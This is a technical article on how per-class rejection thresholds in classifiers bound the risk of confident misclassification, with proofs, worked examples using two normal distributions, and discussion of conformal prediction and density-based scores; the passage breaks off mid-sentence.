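# How per-class out-of-distribution rejection thresholds bound the risk of confident misclassification in a classifier

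## What a per-class rejection threshold does and which error it should bound

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sets of measurements, into classes. It is trained on labelled examples of K classes, called the known classes. In use, it also receives inputs unlike any of those examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Many systems can therefore reject an input, which means they assign it no class and leave the decision to a person or a second check. One way to do this is with per-class rejection thresholds. For each known class, the system scores how unlike that class an input appears, and rules the class out if the score exceeds a set limit. The purpose is to make confident misclassification rare. This error occurs when the system assigns an input to a known class that is not its true class, when it should have rejected the input. Under the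 right conditions, the thresholds put an upper bound on the probability of this error. The bound depends on what the score measures and on which of several similar-sounding errors is meant.

### Near-certainty about a strange input

Most classifiers output, for each class k, a probability p(k|x) that k is the right label for the input x. Neural networks usually compute these probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each class's raw output (its logit) and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The K probabilities therefore add up to one whatever the input is, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If x fits every class badly but fits class 2 a little less badly than the others, class 2 can end up with almost all of the probability. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe this as winning a competition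 among the known classes, which a class can do even when x is far from its examples.

In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) fitted a logistic regression to two clouds of points in the plane. It misclassified almost none of the held-out points from the same two clouds. They then gave it test points from a very different distribution, relatively far from both clouds, and it quite confidently assigned most of them to class 1. Logistic regression in its basic form makes the logarithm of the odds between the classes a linear function of the coordinates, so its confidence keeps rising with distance from the decision boundary, even far from any training data.

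Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved something similar for a large family of neural networks. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If you multiply almost any input by a growing number, it eventually stays in one region. There, the logit of one class exceeds the others by a steadily growing margin, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. This requires only that no two classes share the same linear part in that region. In radial basis function networks, by contrast, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so the probability of every class ends up near 1/K.

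The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) adds that low-dimensional illustrations are a poor guide to deep networks, because many of their far-away points are magnified training examples, which do not translate to high dimensions. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) fixes the far-away case by adding an extra class whose probability dominates as the distance grows.

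Ordinary bounded images show the problem too. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Its average confidence on the real digits it got wrong was 86%. These softmax confidence scores could not be taken at face value, but they were still useful for ranking, since a random digit had higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

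Better networks do not remove the difficulty either. Chen and colleagues withheld half of the aircraft variants in an image collection from training, then examined the withheld aircraft that the classifier labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. With an older image network and a plain confidence threshold, the system accepted 48.4% of these aircraft as known variants. With a much stronger network, it accepted 86.9%, while the share of known aircraft that it both accepted and classified correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%.

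### Two different negative log-probabilities

A natural way to score how foreign an input looks is to take the negative logarithm of a probability, so that unlikely things get high scores. Two quantities go by that description:

- −log p(x|k) measures how rare x is among the inputs of class k.
- −log p(k|x) measures how doubtful the label k is, given that one of the K labels must be right.

For continuous inputs, p(x|k) is a density, a probability per unit of length or volume, so it can exceed 1 and its negative logarithm can fall below zero. This quantity is still called the "negative log-probability".

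Bayes' rule relates the two by p(k|x) = p(x|k) p(k) / p(x), where p(k) is the proportion of class k and p(x) is the overall density of x. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019) attribute the problem to the division by p(x). If x is rare under every class, all the numerators are tiny, but so is the denominator, and the division removes the information about rarity that a rejection rule needs. On measurements of iris flowers, they found that one standard method assigned nearly all of the empty space to a single species, while another assigned an infinite strip of it to one species. Both methods assigned probabilities close to 1 in the empty space, even though their predictions disagreed.

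The numbers are easy to follow in one dimension, with an example that will serve from here on. Class 1 produces inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, class 2 from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and both classes are equally common. For a class with mean μ,

−log p(x|k) = ½ log(2π) + (x − μ)²/2 ≈ 0.919 + (x − μ)²/2,

with natural logarithms throughout. Now take the far-away point x = 10. It lies eight standard deviations from the mean of class 2 and ten from the mean of class 1, so neither class would produce it in any realistic sample. Its score is 0.919 + 32 = 32.92 for class 2 and 50.92 for class 1, where a typical member of either class scores about 1.42 for its own class. The label probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, which is 18. The odds in favour of class 2 are therefore e¹⁸ to 1, p(2|x) is about 0.99999998, and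 −log p(2|x) is about 0.000000015. By the density this is an absurd input. By the label probability it is a model member of class 2.

At x = 1, halfway between the means, the two scores disagree in the opposite direction. Both classes are equally likely, so −log p(k|x) is 0.69 for each, but the density score is 1.42, which is ordinary for either class. A threshold on −log p(k|x) would therefore reject this ordinary input before the absurd input.

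*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that much of the research on detecting foreign inputs confuses doubt about an input's label with evidence that the input is foreign. A photograph that shows objects of several classes has a doubtful label even if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. And a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane that has the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. In the paper's experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, methods that use the logits let through more than 60% of the unknown inputs on average when thresholds were set to keep 95% of the known ones. Density scores also have weaknesses, particularly in high dimensions, but they do measure how closely an input resembles a class.

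### Scores, thresholds and acceptance regions

Write P_j for the distribution of inputs whose true class is j. The class score S_k(x) is any number that is higher the less x resembles class k, and −log p(x|k), or an estimate of it, is the standard example. The class threshold τ_k is the highest score at which class k still accepts an input. All the inputs that class k accepts make up its acceptance region,

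A_k = {x : S_k(x) ≤ τ_k},

and the accepted set of an input is the list of classes that accept it,

C(x) = {k : x ∈ A_k}.

Two probabilities describe how the regions behave on known inputs. The miss rate m_j is the probability that an input from class j falls outside its own class's region, P_j(S_j(x) > τ_j). The cross-class acceptance β_jk is the probability that an input from class j falls inside the region of another class k, P_j(x ∈ A_k). The designer chooses a target α_j for the miss rate, often 5%, and finds a threshold that meets it using a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (Wang and Qiao, 2022) describes this as a hypothesis test for each class of whether x belongs to it, with the miss rate as the test's type I error.

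The accepted set can be empty, hold one class or hold several. An empty set means that x does not resemble any known class. Wang and Qiao treat such an input as an outlier, and they point out that many earlier methods excluded this outcome by requiring the regions to cover the whole input space. A set with several classes means that x resembles more than one class and the scores do not settle which label is right. *Set-valued classification* (2021) notes that a plain "reject" lumps the empty set together with the set of several labels. The difference matters to whoever handles the rejected input, who has to investigate what it is in the first case and choose between a few candidate labels in the second.

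Thresholds on label probabilities tend not to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hechtlinger and colleagues observe that if a class k accepts x whenever p(k|x) is high enough, the inputs most likely to get an empty set are those whose label probabilities are all equal, even though the set for such inputs should ideally list every class.

Guan and Tibshirani also drew such regions for their two clouds, using the densest region that holds 95% of each class's distribution. The regions excluded the far-away test points, and most training points kept their correct label. However, they computed these regions from the true densities, which are unknown in practice.

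In the running example, each class accepts inputs within 1.96 of its mean, which corresponds to a score threshold of 0.919 + 1.96²/2 ≈ 2.84 for both classes. Both miss rates are 5%, since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Class 1 accepts inputs from −1.96 to 1.96 and class 2 from 0.04 to 3.96, so the two regions overlap over most of the space between the means.

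### Two ways to turn the regions into a decision

In addition to acceptance regions, the system needs a rule that assigns each input to a class or rejects it. Two rules are natural.

Under the single-acceptance rule, the system assigns x to class k only if k alone accepts it. If no class accepts x, or more than one does, the system rejects it.

Under the top-class rule, the classifier predicts the most probable class, and the system rejects x only if it exceeds that class's threshold, regardless of the other classes' thresholds. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule of this form, applying the threshold of the class with the largest logit. The rule is easy to add to an existing classifier because it needs one comparison per input and leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged.

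In the running example the rules part ways exactly where the regions overlap:

| Input x | Accepted set C(x) | Single-acceptance rule | Top-class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.96 | empty | reject | reject |
| −1.96 to 0.04 | class 1 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 0.04 to 1 | classes 1 and 2 | reject | class 1 |
| 1 to 1.96 | classes 1 and 2 | reject | class 2 |
| 1.96 to 3.96 | class 2 | class 2 | class 2 |
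| above 3.96 | empty | reject | reject |

If the second mean moves from 2 to 4, class 2 accepts inputs from 2.04 to 5.96, the two regions no longer overlap, and the two rules agree everywhere. The choice of rule therefore matters where classes lie close together. The single-acceptance rule is more cautious there, but it rejects many inputs that the top-class rule would have labelled correctly.

### Which error to bound

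The "error rate" of a classifier that can reject inputs may refer to any of three probabilities, and a low value for one does not guarantee a low value for the others.

The wrong-assignment rate for class j, e_j, is the probability under P_j that the system assigns an input to a known class other than j. Rejected inputs count in the total but not as errors. The average of e_j over the known classes, weighted by how common each class is, equals the probability that a known input is accepted and misclassified. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) calls the empirical version of this average the generalized risk.

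**Error among accepted inputs** is the share of wrong assignments among the inputs the system did not reject. Traub and colleagues list it under its usual name, selective risk. It equals the generalized risk divided by the fraction of inputs accepted, so it is always at least as large as the generalized risk. Stricter thresholds can lower the generalized risk while raising the selective risk. Suppose a system accepts 900 of 1,000 known inputs and gets 20 of those wrong. If stricter thresholds cut the accepted inputs to 500 and the errors to 15, the generalized risk falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the selective risk rises from 2.2% to 3%. A patient who has just received an automated diagnosis will care about the selective risk, while a hospital that wants to know how many unflagged mistakes to expect per thousand scans needs the generalized risk.

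The outlier acceptance rate ρ is the probability that the system assigns an input from no known class to one of the known classes. Every such assignment is a mistake, and the number of mistakes depends on what the unknown inputs look like, which the labelled data don't show. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) treats this error separately in its cost model, which has one cost for mislabelling a known input, another for rejecting a known input and a third for accepting an outlier.

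A common practice is to set the threshold so that the system keeps 95% of the known inputs. By itself this fixes none of the three, and it doesn't guarantee that the system keeps 95% of each class. Guarrera and colleagues showed that one overall threshold produces very different rejection rates in different classes, and that the overall rate drifts from its 5% target whenever the mix of classes changes, even if the inputs within each class stay the same.

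Setting a separate 5% miss rate for every class does not determine e_j, because the miss rate only measures how often class j rejects its own inputs. In the running example, class 1 accepts an input at 1.5 whose true class is 1, so the input counts towards the 95%, but the top-class rule assigns it to class 2. The error among accepted inputs is even harder to determine from the miss rates, since it also depends on the proportions of the classes and on how much the system rejects.

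Chen and colleagues report results relevant to ρ for NCI-OOD, a recent detection method. On three image collections, it rejected between 5.5% and 5.8% of the known inputs, close to the customary 5%, but accepted between 95% and 98% of the unknown inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9.

A perfect density model would not settle ρ either. Li and colleagues use the same two normal distributions as the running example, with mean 0 for the known data and mean 2 for the unknown. The true density of the known data is not the best detector here because it treats inputs at −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although the unknown inputs lie to the right. Detection works best when the model's mean is shifted towards minus infinity. The shifted model describes the known data badly, but it ranks larger values as more suspicious. Choosing that shift requires knowing where the unknown inputs lie.

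This leaves e_j as the error that thresholds set from labelled data might bound without assuming anything about class proportions or unknown inputs. The 95% alone does not rule out wrong assignments, but under the single-acceptance rule the system cannot assign an input to a wrong class if the input's own class accepts it.

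## Choosing the decision rule that makes the bound hold

Under the single-acceptance rule, if an input's own class accepts it, the system either labels it correctly or rejects it. The system can therefore misclassify an input of class j only if class j does not accept it. This happens with probability m_j, so the miss rate is an upper bound on the probability of confident misclassification.

### The proof and its conditions

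In symbols, the argument has three steps:

1. A wrong assignment of an input x from class j means that C(x) = {k} for some class k other than j.
2. Then j is not in C(x), so S_j(x) > τ_j by the definition of the acceptance region.
3. Every wrong assignment is therefore also a refusal by class j, and an event cannot be more probable than an event that contains it. Hence

e_j ≤ P_j(S_j(x) > τ_j) = m_j.

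Now let π_j be the proportion of class j among the known inputs. The overall probability of a wrong assignment is then Σ π_j e_j, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term:

Σ π_j e_j ≤ Σ π_j m_j ≤ max m_j.

If every class has a miss rate of at most 5%, the system assigns at most 5% of known inputs to a wrong class. This is true whether the classes are equally common or one of them makes up 99% of the inputs.

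The bound is independent of the class proportions only because each class has its own limit. Suppose class 1 supplies 95% of the inputs, class 2 supplies the rest, and the designer limits only the overall miss rate, to 5%. A system that accepts every class-1 input and refuses every class-2 input meets this limit, but its miss rate for class 2 is 100%. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, give a milder example with two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, one of which supplies 95% of the inputs. When they control only the overall rate, the system accepts nearly all inputs from the common class but can accept quite a low share from the rare class.

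The proof uses no property of the score, so the bound holds for a density, a distance, the output of a badly trained network, or even pure noise. Suppose there are two classes, and each class's test independently fails a random 5% of inputs. A class-1 input gets the wrong label if it fails the class-1 test and passes the class-2 test, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, within the bound. But it gets the right label equally rarely, and the system rejects the remaining 90.5%. Half of the labels it assigns are wrong. With a poor score, the bound still holds, but the system is useless because the single-acceptance rule rejects almost everything.

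The proof requires the class-j inputs that arrive in use to follow P_j, the distribution for which m_j was the miss rate. It also uses the actual miss rate m_j rather than the target α_j, so the designer has to estimate m_j from held-out data.

### Where the slack comes from

The inequality is often loose, and it is possible to say exactly by how much. When class j refuses one of its own inputs, one of three things happens: no class accepts the input, exactly one wrong class accepts it, or two or more wrong classes accept it. Only an input that exactly one wrong class accepts receives a wrong label. Subtracting the other two cases gives

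e_j = m_j − P_j(no class accepts) − P_j(two or more wrong classes accept and class j does not).

In the running example, the class means are 0 and 4, and each class accepts inputs within 1.96 of its mean. Class 1 rejects 5% of its own inputs, so the bound is 5%. The true error is 2.07%, the probability that a class-1 input falls between 2.04 and 5.96, where class 2 accepts it. Neither class accepts the other 2.93%: 2.50% lie below −1.96, 0.43% lie between 1.96 and 2.04, and a negligible share lies above 5.96.

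The last term of the formula is always zero with two classes, because there is only one wrong class, but it can be substantial with many. For example, the single-acceptance rule rejects a photograph of one dog breed if it falls outside that breed's region but inside the regions of two similar breeds. The cross-class acceptance rates β_jk separately limit the error, because an input can be assigned to a wrong class only if that class accepts it.

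The proof does not depend on rejecting inputs that no class accepts. If the system assigned all of them to some class, a class-j input could still go to a wrong class only if class j did not accept it, so e_j would still be at most m_j. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) does this for two classes, rejecting only inputs that both accept and assigning those that neither accepts to one fixed class. In the running example, assigning all such inputs to class 2 would raise the class-1 error from 2.07% to exactly 5%, so no bound that depends only on m_j can be lower than m_j. For inputs from known classes, the guarantee comes from rejecting inputs that more than one class accepts. Rejecting inputs that no class accepts reduces the error further and is the only protection the thresholds give against inputs of no known class.

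### Why the top-class rule breaks the proof

Under the top-class rule, if an input comes from class 1 but the classifier ranks class 2 first, the system never checks the threshold for class 1. It can therefore assign the input to class 2 even if the input would pass the class 1 threshold. The second step of the proof then fails, because a wrong assignment no longer implies that the input failed the threshold of its true class.

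With the means at 0 and 2 and both classes equally common, the classifier ranks class 2 first for every input above 1, and class 2 accepts inputs up to 3.96. A class-1 input falls between 1 and 3.96, and is therefore misclassified, with probability 15.9%. That is about three times m_1, the 5% miss rate that a designer might have set for each class and expected to cap the errors. The error would also be 15.9% without any thresholds, because they prevent errors only on class-1 inputs above 3.96, which are about four in 100,000.

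The single-acceptance rule assigns a class-1 input to class 2 only if the input falls between 1.96 and 3.96, where class 1 rejects it. This happens with probability 2.5%. The tradeoff is that the system accepts only about 52% of the inputs, labeling 49% correctly and 2.5% incorrectly. It rejects 46% because both classes accept them and another 2.5% because neither does.

The top-class error does have a bound of its own. Split the wrong assignments according to whether class j accepts the input. Where class j refuses, their probability is at most m_j. Where class j accepts, the classifier must have put another accepting class first. Therefore

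e_j ≤ m_j + P_j(class j accepts, but another accepting class comes first).

In the example, wrong assignments of inputs that class 1 rejects contribute 2.5% to the error for class 1, and conflicts contribute 13.4%. The miss rates don't limit the conflicts, which also depend on how common the classes are. If class 2 is nine times as common as class 1, the classifier ranks class 2 first from −0.10 upwards, and the top-class rule assigns every input between 0.04 and 3.96 to class 2. The error for class 1 then rises to 48.4%, although the miss rate is still 5%. Under the single-acceptance rule, the error stays at 2.5% because the regions depend only on the densities.

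Sadinle and colleagues found a similar imbalance on real data. They sorted 4,177 abalones, a kind of sea snail, into three age groups from measurements such as length and weight. One of their classifiers named the most probable group and rejected the animal if that group's probability was below 0.6. They chose this threshold so that 90% of all animals would be either classified correctly or rejected. On the test animals, the classifier put 4.5% of the young group, 22% of the middle group and 6.1% of the old group into a wrong group. The middle group overlaps with both of the others, so most of the errors occurred there under a common threshold.

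The two rules can also agree. If no two acceptance regions overlap, only class k accepts the inputs that the top-class rule assigns to k, so the single-acceptance rule also assigns them to k and the bound e_j ≤ m_j carries over. For the rules to agree on every input, it must also be true that the only class accepting an input is the most probable one. Requiring p(k|x) > 1/2 for acceptance ensures both conditions, because the label probabilities add up to one and at most one can exceed 1/2. On the iris measurements mentioned earlier, Sadinle and colleagues set thresholds that kept 98% of each of the three species and obtained minimum label probabilities of 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660. All three exceed 1/2, so the two rules would give identical decisions. For the abalones, keeping 90% of each age group required minimum probabilities of only 0.21, 0.22 and 0.22. Each test animal was then accepted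 by at least one group, and by 1.77 on average, so the single-acceptance rule would reject at least 38% of the animals.

### Rejecting as few inputs as possible

A class's miss rate sets what share of its own inputs it refuses, but not which ones. In the running example, each class refuses 2.5% of its inputs on either side of its mean. If each class instead refuses 5% on the side facing the other class, then with the means at 0 and 2, class 1 accepts everything below 1.645 and class 2 accepts everything above 0.355. The miss rates are still 5%, but the region of conflict is smaller, and the single-acceptance rule accepts 69% of the inputs instead of 52%. However, at least one class now accepts every input, so the error for each class rises to exactly 5%, the most the bound allows, and class 2 accepts the absurd input at x = 10.

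Jing Lei posed this as an optimisation problem in *Classification with Confidence* (Biometrika, 2014). *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (Wang and Qiao, 2018) describes the problem as choosing two regions that together cover the input space and each contain at least 1 − α_j of their own class, while making the probability of the overlap as small as possible. Under certain conditions, the optimal regions come from thresholds on the label probability, so that one class accepts x when p(1|x) is above one value and the other accepts x when it is below another. The one-sided regions in the running example follow this rule, since each class accepts inputs whose probability for that class is at least 0.216.

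Lei's method estimates the label probabilities and then applies thresholds to the estimates. Wang and Qiao object that estimating probabilities can be harder than classifying, especially when each input has many measurements. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide-margin boundary, to find the two borders of the overlap directly.

Sadinle and colleagues extended the problem to any number of classes and dropped the requirement that the regions cover every input. They minimise the average number of classes that accept an input, subject to a separate limit on each class's miss rate. The solution accepts class k whenever p(k|x) is at least t_k, with t_k chosen so that class k accepts a fraction of exactly 1 − α_k of its own inputs. The same regions also minimise, for every class, the probability of accepting an input from another class.

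The proof treats each class as a hypothesis test. For class k, it tests "x comes from class k" against "x comes from the mixture of the other known classes". The most powerful test accepts a fixed share of class k and as little as possible of the mixture. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test accepts x when the ratio of class k's density to the mixture's density is high enough. The log odds of k given x equal the log of this ratio plus a constant that depends on how common k is, so a threshold on the ratio is also a threshold on p(k|x). The test is optimal only if p(k|x) is known correctly, but the bound e_j ≤ m_j holds even if it isn't.

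Thresholds on the label probability tend to give empty sets to ambiguous inputs, as Hechtlinger and colleagues observed. Sadinle and colleagues show this with three overlapping normal distributions in the plane. At a 20% miss rate per class, the optimal regions do not overlap, and ambiguous inputs fall in a gap between them. At 10%, the gap is smaller and there is some overlap. At 5%, the gap is gone and the overlap is larger. Lei (2016), in *Set-valued Classification with Confidence*, notes that in other cases the inputs with an empty set look like outliers. Sadinle and colleagues recommend lowering the thresholds gradually until no gap remains, so that ambiguous inputs receive several labels. For a system that must also reject inputs from unknown classes, this would remove the empty sets it relies on to do so.

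The number of conflicts depends heavily on the task. Lei applied the method to 2,007 test images of handwritten digits with a 5% target for each digit. The method left one label for 1,918 images, two for 87 and three for 2, so the single-acceptance rule would accept 95.6% of the images.

Kalan and colleagues studied how closely a system can approach the smallest possible overlap when it learns the regions from n labelled examples. They restrict the regions to a fixed family of rules and measure the family's richness by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can separate in every possible way. The excess abstention is the probability of the overlap minus the lowest value that any allowed pair of regions can reach. For any data distribution, their procedure keeps this excess to roughly √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no procedure can do better in the worst case.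 Using four times as many examples therefore roughly halves the bound on the excess.

Their procedure needs some leeway in the miss rates, however, and they prove that deterministic rules cannot always do without it, using an example with only two possible inputs, a and b. Class 0 produces a with probability α_0 and b otherwise. Class 1 produces b with probability α_1 and a otherwise. The family contains four rules: accept everything, accept nothing, accept only a, or accept only b. If class 0 accepts only b and class 1 accepts only a, the miss rates are exactly α_0 and α_1, and there is no overlap. But if the designer requires miss rates strictly below α_0 and α_1, each class can use only the rule that accepts everything. Both classes then accept every input, so the system always abstains and the excess abstention is 100%.

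This example is a worst case, with a very small family of rules and a limit that the best rules meet exactly. A continuous score with an adjustable threshold would normally allow a slightly lower miss rate for slightly more overlap. Still, a designer who can only estimate the miss rates has to aim below the limit to be safe, and the example shows that overlap can jump as a result. Kalan and colleagues restore the exact limits by randomising. If the learned rule for a class may have a miss rate of up to 6% and the limit is 5%, the procedure keeps the learned rule with probability 5/6 and otherwise lets the class accept everything, which makes its miss rate zero. The miss rate averaged over the random choice is then at most 5/6 × 6% = 5%, but the one system actually drawn may exceed 5%.

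Neural networks trained for this purpose were also compared with Lei's method, at a target miss rate of 5% for both classes. On 19,020 simulated telescope events of two kinds, Lei's method abstained on 59.7% of the test events, and the better of the two network versions abstained on 43.3%, with average miss rates of 4.2% and 4.9%. On recordings of vowel sounds, the same version reduced abstention from 56.1% to 44.8%, but one of its miss rates averaged 5.5%. The version of Lei's method in this comparison used nonparametric estimates of the label probabilities, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model. The networks' miss rates are close to the target but not reliably below it, and the bound on wrong assignments is only as low as the actual miss rate.

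### A different bound from the label probabilities

Thresholds on the label probability also lead to a bound that does not involve the miss rate. Let the score be −log p(k|x). Class k then accepts x when p(k|x) ≥ e^(−τ_k). If p(k|x) is correct, an input x that the system assigns to k belongs to another known class with probability 1 − p(k|x), which is at most 1 − e^(−τ_k). Averaging over all inputs that the system assigns to k gives

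P(true class is not k | assigned to k) ≤ 1 − e^(−τ_k).

A threshold of τ_k = 0.0513 corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and so to an error of at most 5%. For small thresholds, the error bound is close to τ_k. Because 0.95 is above 1/2, the single-acceptance rule and the top-class rule give the same decisions here, and the bound holds for both.

The miss rate limits the share of class-j inputs that receive a wrong label, whereas this bound, 1 − e^(−τ_k), limits the share of inputs labelled k that are not k. A doctor who reads the label "benign" wants to know how often that label is wrong, but a patient with a malignant tumour is better served by a limit on how often malignant tumours receive another label. The abalone classifier, for example, required a probability of 0.6. If its probabilities had been correct, at most 40% of the animals with any given label would have been mislabelled,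 but this did not prevent the errors from concentrating in the middle group.

With the means at 0 and 2 and equal proportions, class 2 reaches a probability of 0.95 at x = 2.47. The system assigns 0.67% of class-1 inputs and 31.9% of class-2 inputs to class 2, so 2.1% of its class-2 labels are wrong. This is less than 5% because most of the accepted inputs have a probability well above the 0.95 minimum.

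The weak point of the bound is its assumption that the classifier's probabilities are correct. With a threshold above 1/2, the bound holds even if they are not correct at every x, as long as the classifier is calibrated for each class: among all inputs to which it gives probability v for class k, a fraction v must belong to k. If an overconfident classifier doubles every log-odds, it outputs 0.95 where the true probability is 0.81. Class 2 then starts to accept inputs at 1.74 instead of 2.47, and 6.4% of the inputs labelled 2 are wrong, which is more than the bound allows.

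Changes in the class proportions also break the bound, because p(k|x) depends on them. If the classifier is correct for equal proportions but class 2 later makes up only a tenth of the inputs, the share of wrong labels among inputs labelled 2 rises from 2.1% to 16%. Such a change does not affect the miss-rate bound.

The bound also does not cover inputs from unknown classes. The far-away input at x = 10 easily passes the threshold for class 2, but if it belongs to no known class, that assignment is wrong, however well calibrated the classifier is on known inputs.

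### Error among the accepted inputs

Dividing by a, the share of known inputs that the system accepts, turns the limit on wrong assignments into a limit on the error among accepted inputs:

error among accepted inputs = (Σ π_j e_j) / a ≤ (max m_j) / a.

With a maximum miss rate of 5%, the limit is 5.6% if the system accepts 90% of the inputs, 9.7% if it accepts 51.6%, and 50% if it accepts 10%. This assumes that all inputs belong to known classes. The running example with means at 0 and 2 shows how much the choice of rule and regions matters:

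| Decision rule and regions | Wrong assignments, per class | Inputs accepted | Error among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-acceptance, within 1.96 of the mean | 2.5% | 51.6% | 4.8% |
| Single-acceptance, one-sided regions | 5.0% | 68.9% | 7.3% |
| Single-acceptance, random scores | 4.75% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Top-class, within 1.96 of the mean | 15.9% | 97.5% | 16.3% |
| Label probability of at least 0.95 | 0.7% | 32.5% | 2.1% |

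The simple limit of 9.7% for the two-sided regions is twice the true value of 4.8%, because it ignores the slack. For two classes, the slack consists entirely of inputs that no class accepts, and subtracting it makes the calculation exact. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove this for conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds by comparing scores with those of earlier labelled examples. Let ε be the probability that the accepted set lacks the true class. An empty set always lacks it, and a set with both classes never does. Whatever remains of ε must come from sets with a single class, so

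error among accepted inputs = (ε − P(empty set)) / P(one class).

For the two-sided regions, this gives (5% − 2.5%)/51.6% = 4.8%, as in the table. With more than two classes, the formula gives an upper limit, because some misses are inputs that two or more wrong classes accept.

The formula is practical because counting empty sets and single-label predictions doesn't require knowing the true classes. Suppose a system with ε = 5% receives 1,000 inputs, gives 20 of them an empty set and gives 850 a single label. The expected number of misses is 50, and the empty sets account for 20 of them, so about 30 of the 850 labels, or 3.5%, should be wrong. The estimate becomes noisy when ε is large and few inputs receive a single label. It is also wrong if some inputs belong to no known class. If 40 such inputs are added and all get empty sets, the same calculation gives an error rate of −0.9%, although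 the 850 labels are the same.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues argue that earlier papers on this use of conformal prediction either had the wrong formula or applied the correct one where it does not strictly hold. The correct formula is exact when the system learns the true label after each input and updates itself. With a fixed calibration set, they run the system at a stricter level than ε to allow for estimation error. Their printed limit uses this stricter level in the numerator, but their derivation supports only the original ε, which gives a somewhat higher limit.

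Each class has a similar formula, but unlabelled inputs are not enough to evaluate it, because the true class of an input that receives an empty set is unknown. A cautious designer can assume that none of the misses were empty sets, which again gives the miss rate divided by the class's acceptance rate.

Stricter thresholds do not always help, because raising ε reduces some two-class sets to one class but also empties some one-class sets. In one experiment with a nearest-neighbour method on chemical data, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that no value of ε gave a single label to more than about 40% of the inputs. Some rejection rates occurred at two values of ε, and the smaller value always had the lower error rate.

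A designer can also directly control the error among accepted inputs. In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst who reports a set of labels only when it is informative, for instance when it contains a single label. They limit the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported sets that lack the true class. The usual 95% guarantee for all inputs does not keep this rate to 5%. A set that contains every label always includes the true class, so leaving out such sets removes only successes and raises the share of failures among the rest.

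If an analyst knows the label probabilities, only single labels count as informative, and all correct labels are equally valuable, the best policy is to report the most probable class when its probability exceeds a common threshold. For a 5% error limit, this threshold can be lower than 0.95 because the limit applies to the average over reported labels, not to each label separately. In the running example with means at 0 and 2, a threshold of about 0.86 brings the error among accepted inputs to 5%, and the system accepts 57% of inputs. Requiring a probability of 0.95 for each label would reduce that share to 32.5%.

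Real systems have only estimated probabilities, so Solomon and colleagues adjust the policy with a calibration set and report a guarantee that holds for finite samples. They assume that the calibration examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution, including the same class proportions. The guarantee is an average over all reported labels and does not set a separate limit for each true class, so a system can meet it while misclassifying most inputs from a rare class.

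## Choosing the score for each class

The bound e_j ≤ m_j holds for any class score, as long as the designer fixes the score before using the calibration set to choose and check the thresholds. A designer who tries ten scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest apparent miss rate will probably underestimate that score's true miss rate. For a given bound, the score determines how many known inputs the system rejects and how many inputs of no known class it accepts.

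Only the order in which a score ranks inputs matters. If you double every score of class k and also double τ_k, the acceptance region stays the same. The scores of different classes don't need a common scale either, because the system compares each score only with its own class's threshold. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest that the reliance on ranking alone is why density scores can work with thousands of measurements per input, where accurate density estimation is very difficult. An estimate far from the true density can still give nearly the right regions if it ranks the inputs in nearly the right order.

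### Scores that use one class at a time

The most direct score is an estimate of the class density. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each of the n_k training examples of class k and averages the bumps:

p̂(x|k) = (1/n_k) Σ K_h(x − x_i).

K_h is usually a normal density of width h, and the score is −log p̂(x|k). The method needs almost no training, but prediction is slow because the system compares each new input with every stored example. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, each stored as 2,048 numbers, that takes about 2.5 billion multiplications per input.

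According to Hechtlinger and colleagues, a faster substitute is the distance D from x to its r-th nearest training example in the class. The ball of radius D around x contains r of the n_k examples. In d dimensions its volume is V·Dᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the density near x is roughly r/(n_k V Dᵈ). The negative logarithm of this estimate is d log D plus a constant, so ranking inputs by increasing distance is the same as ranking them by decreasing estimated density. The designer has to choose r instead of the width h.

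If the inputs are images, a designer can fit a normal distribution to each class in the feature space of a trained network. The features h(x) are the m numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the usual recipe: take the average feature vector μ_k of each class, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ for all classes from the deviations of the training examples from their own class averages. The score is then

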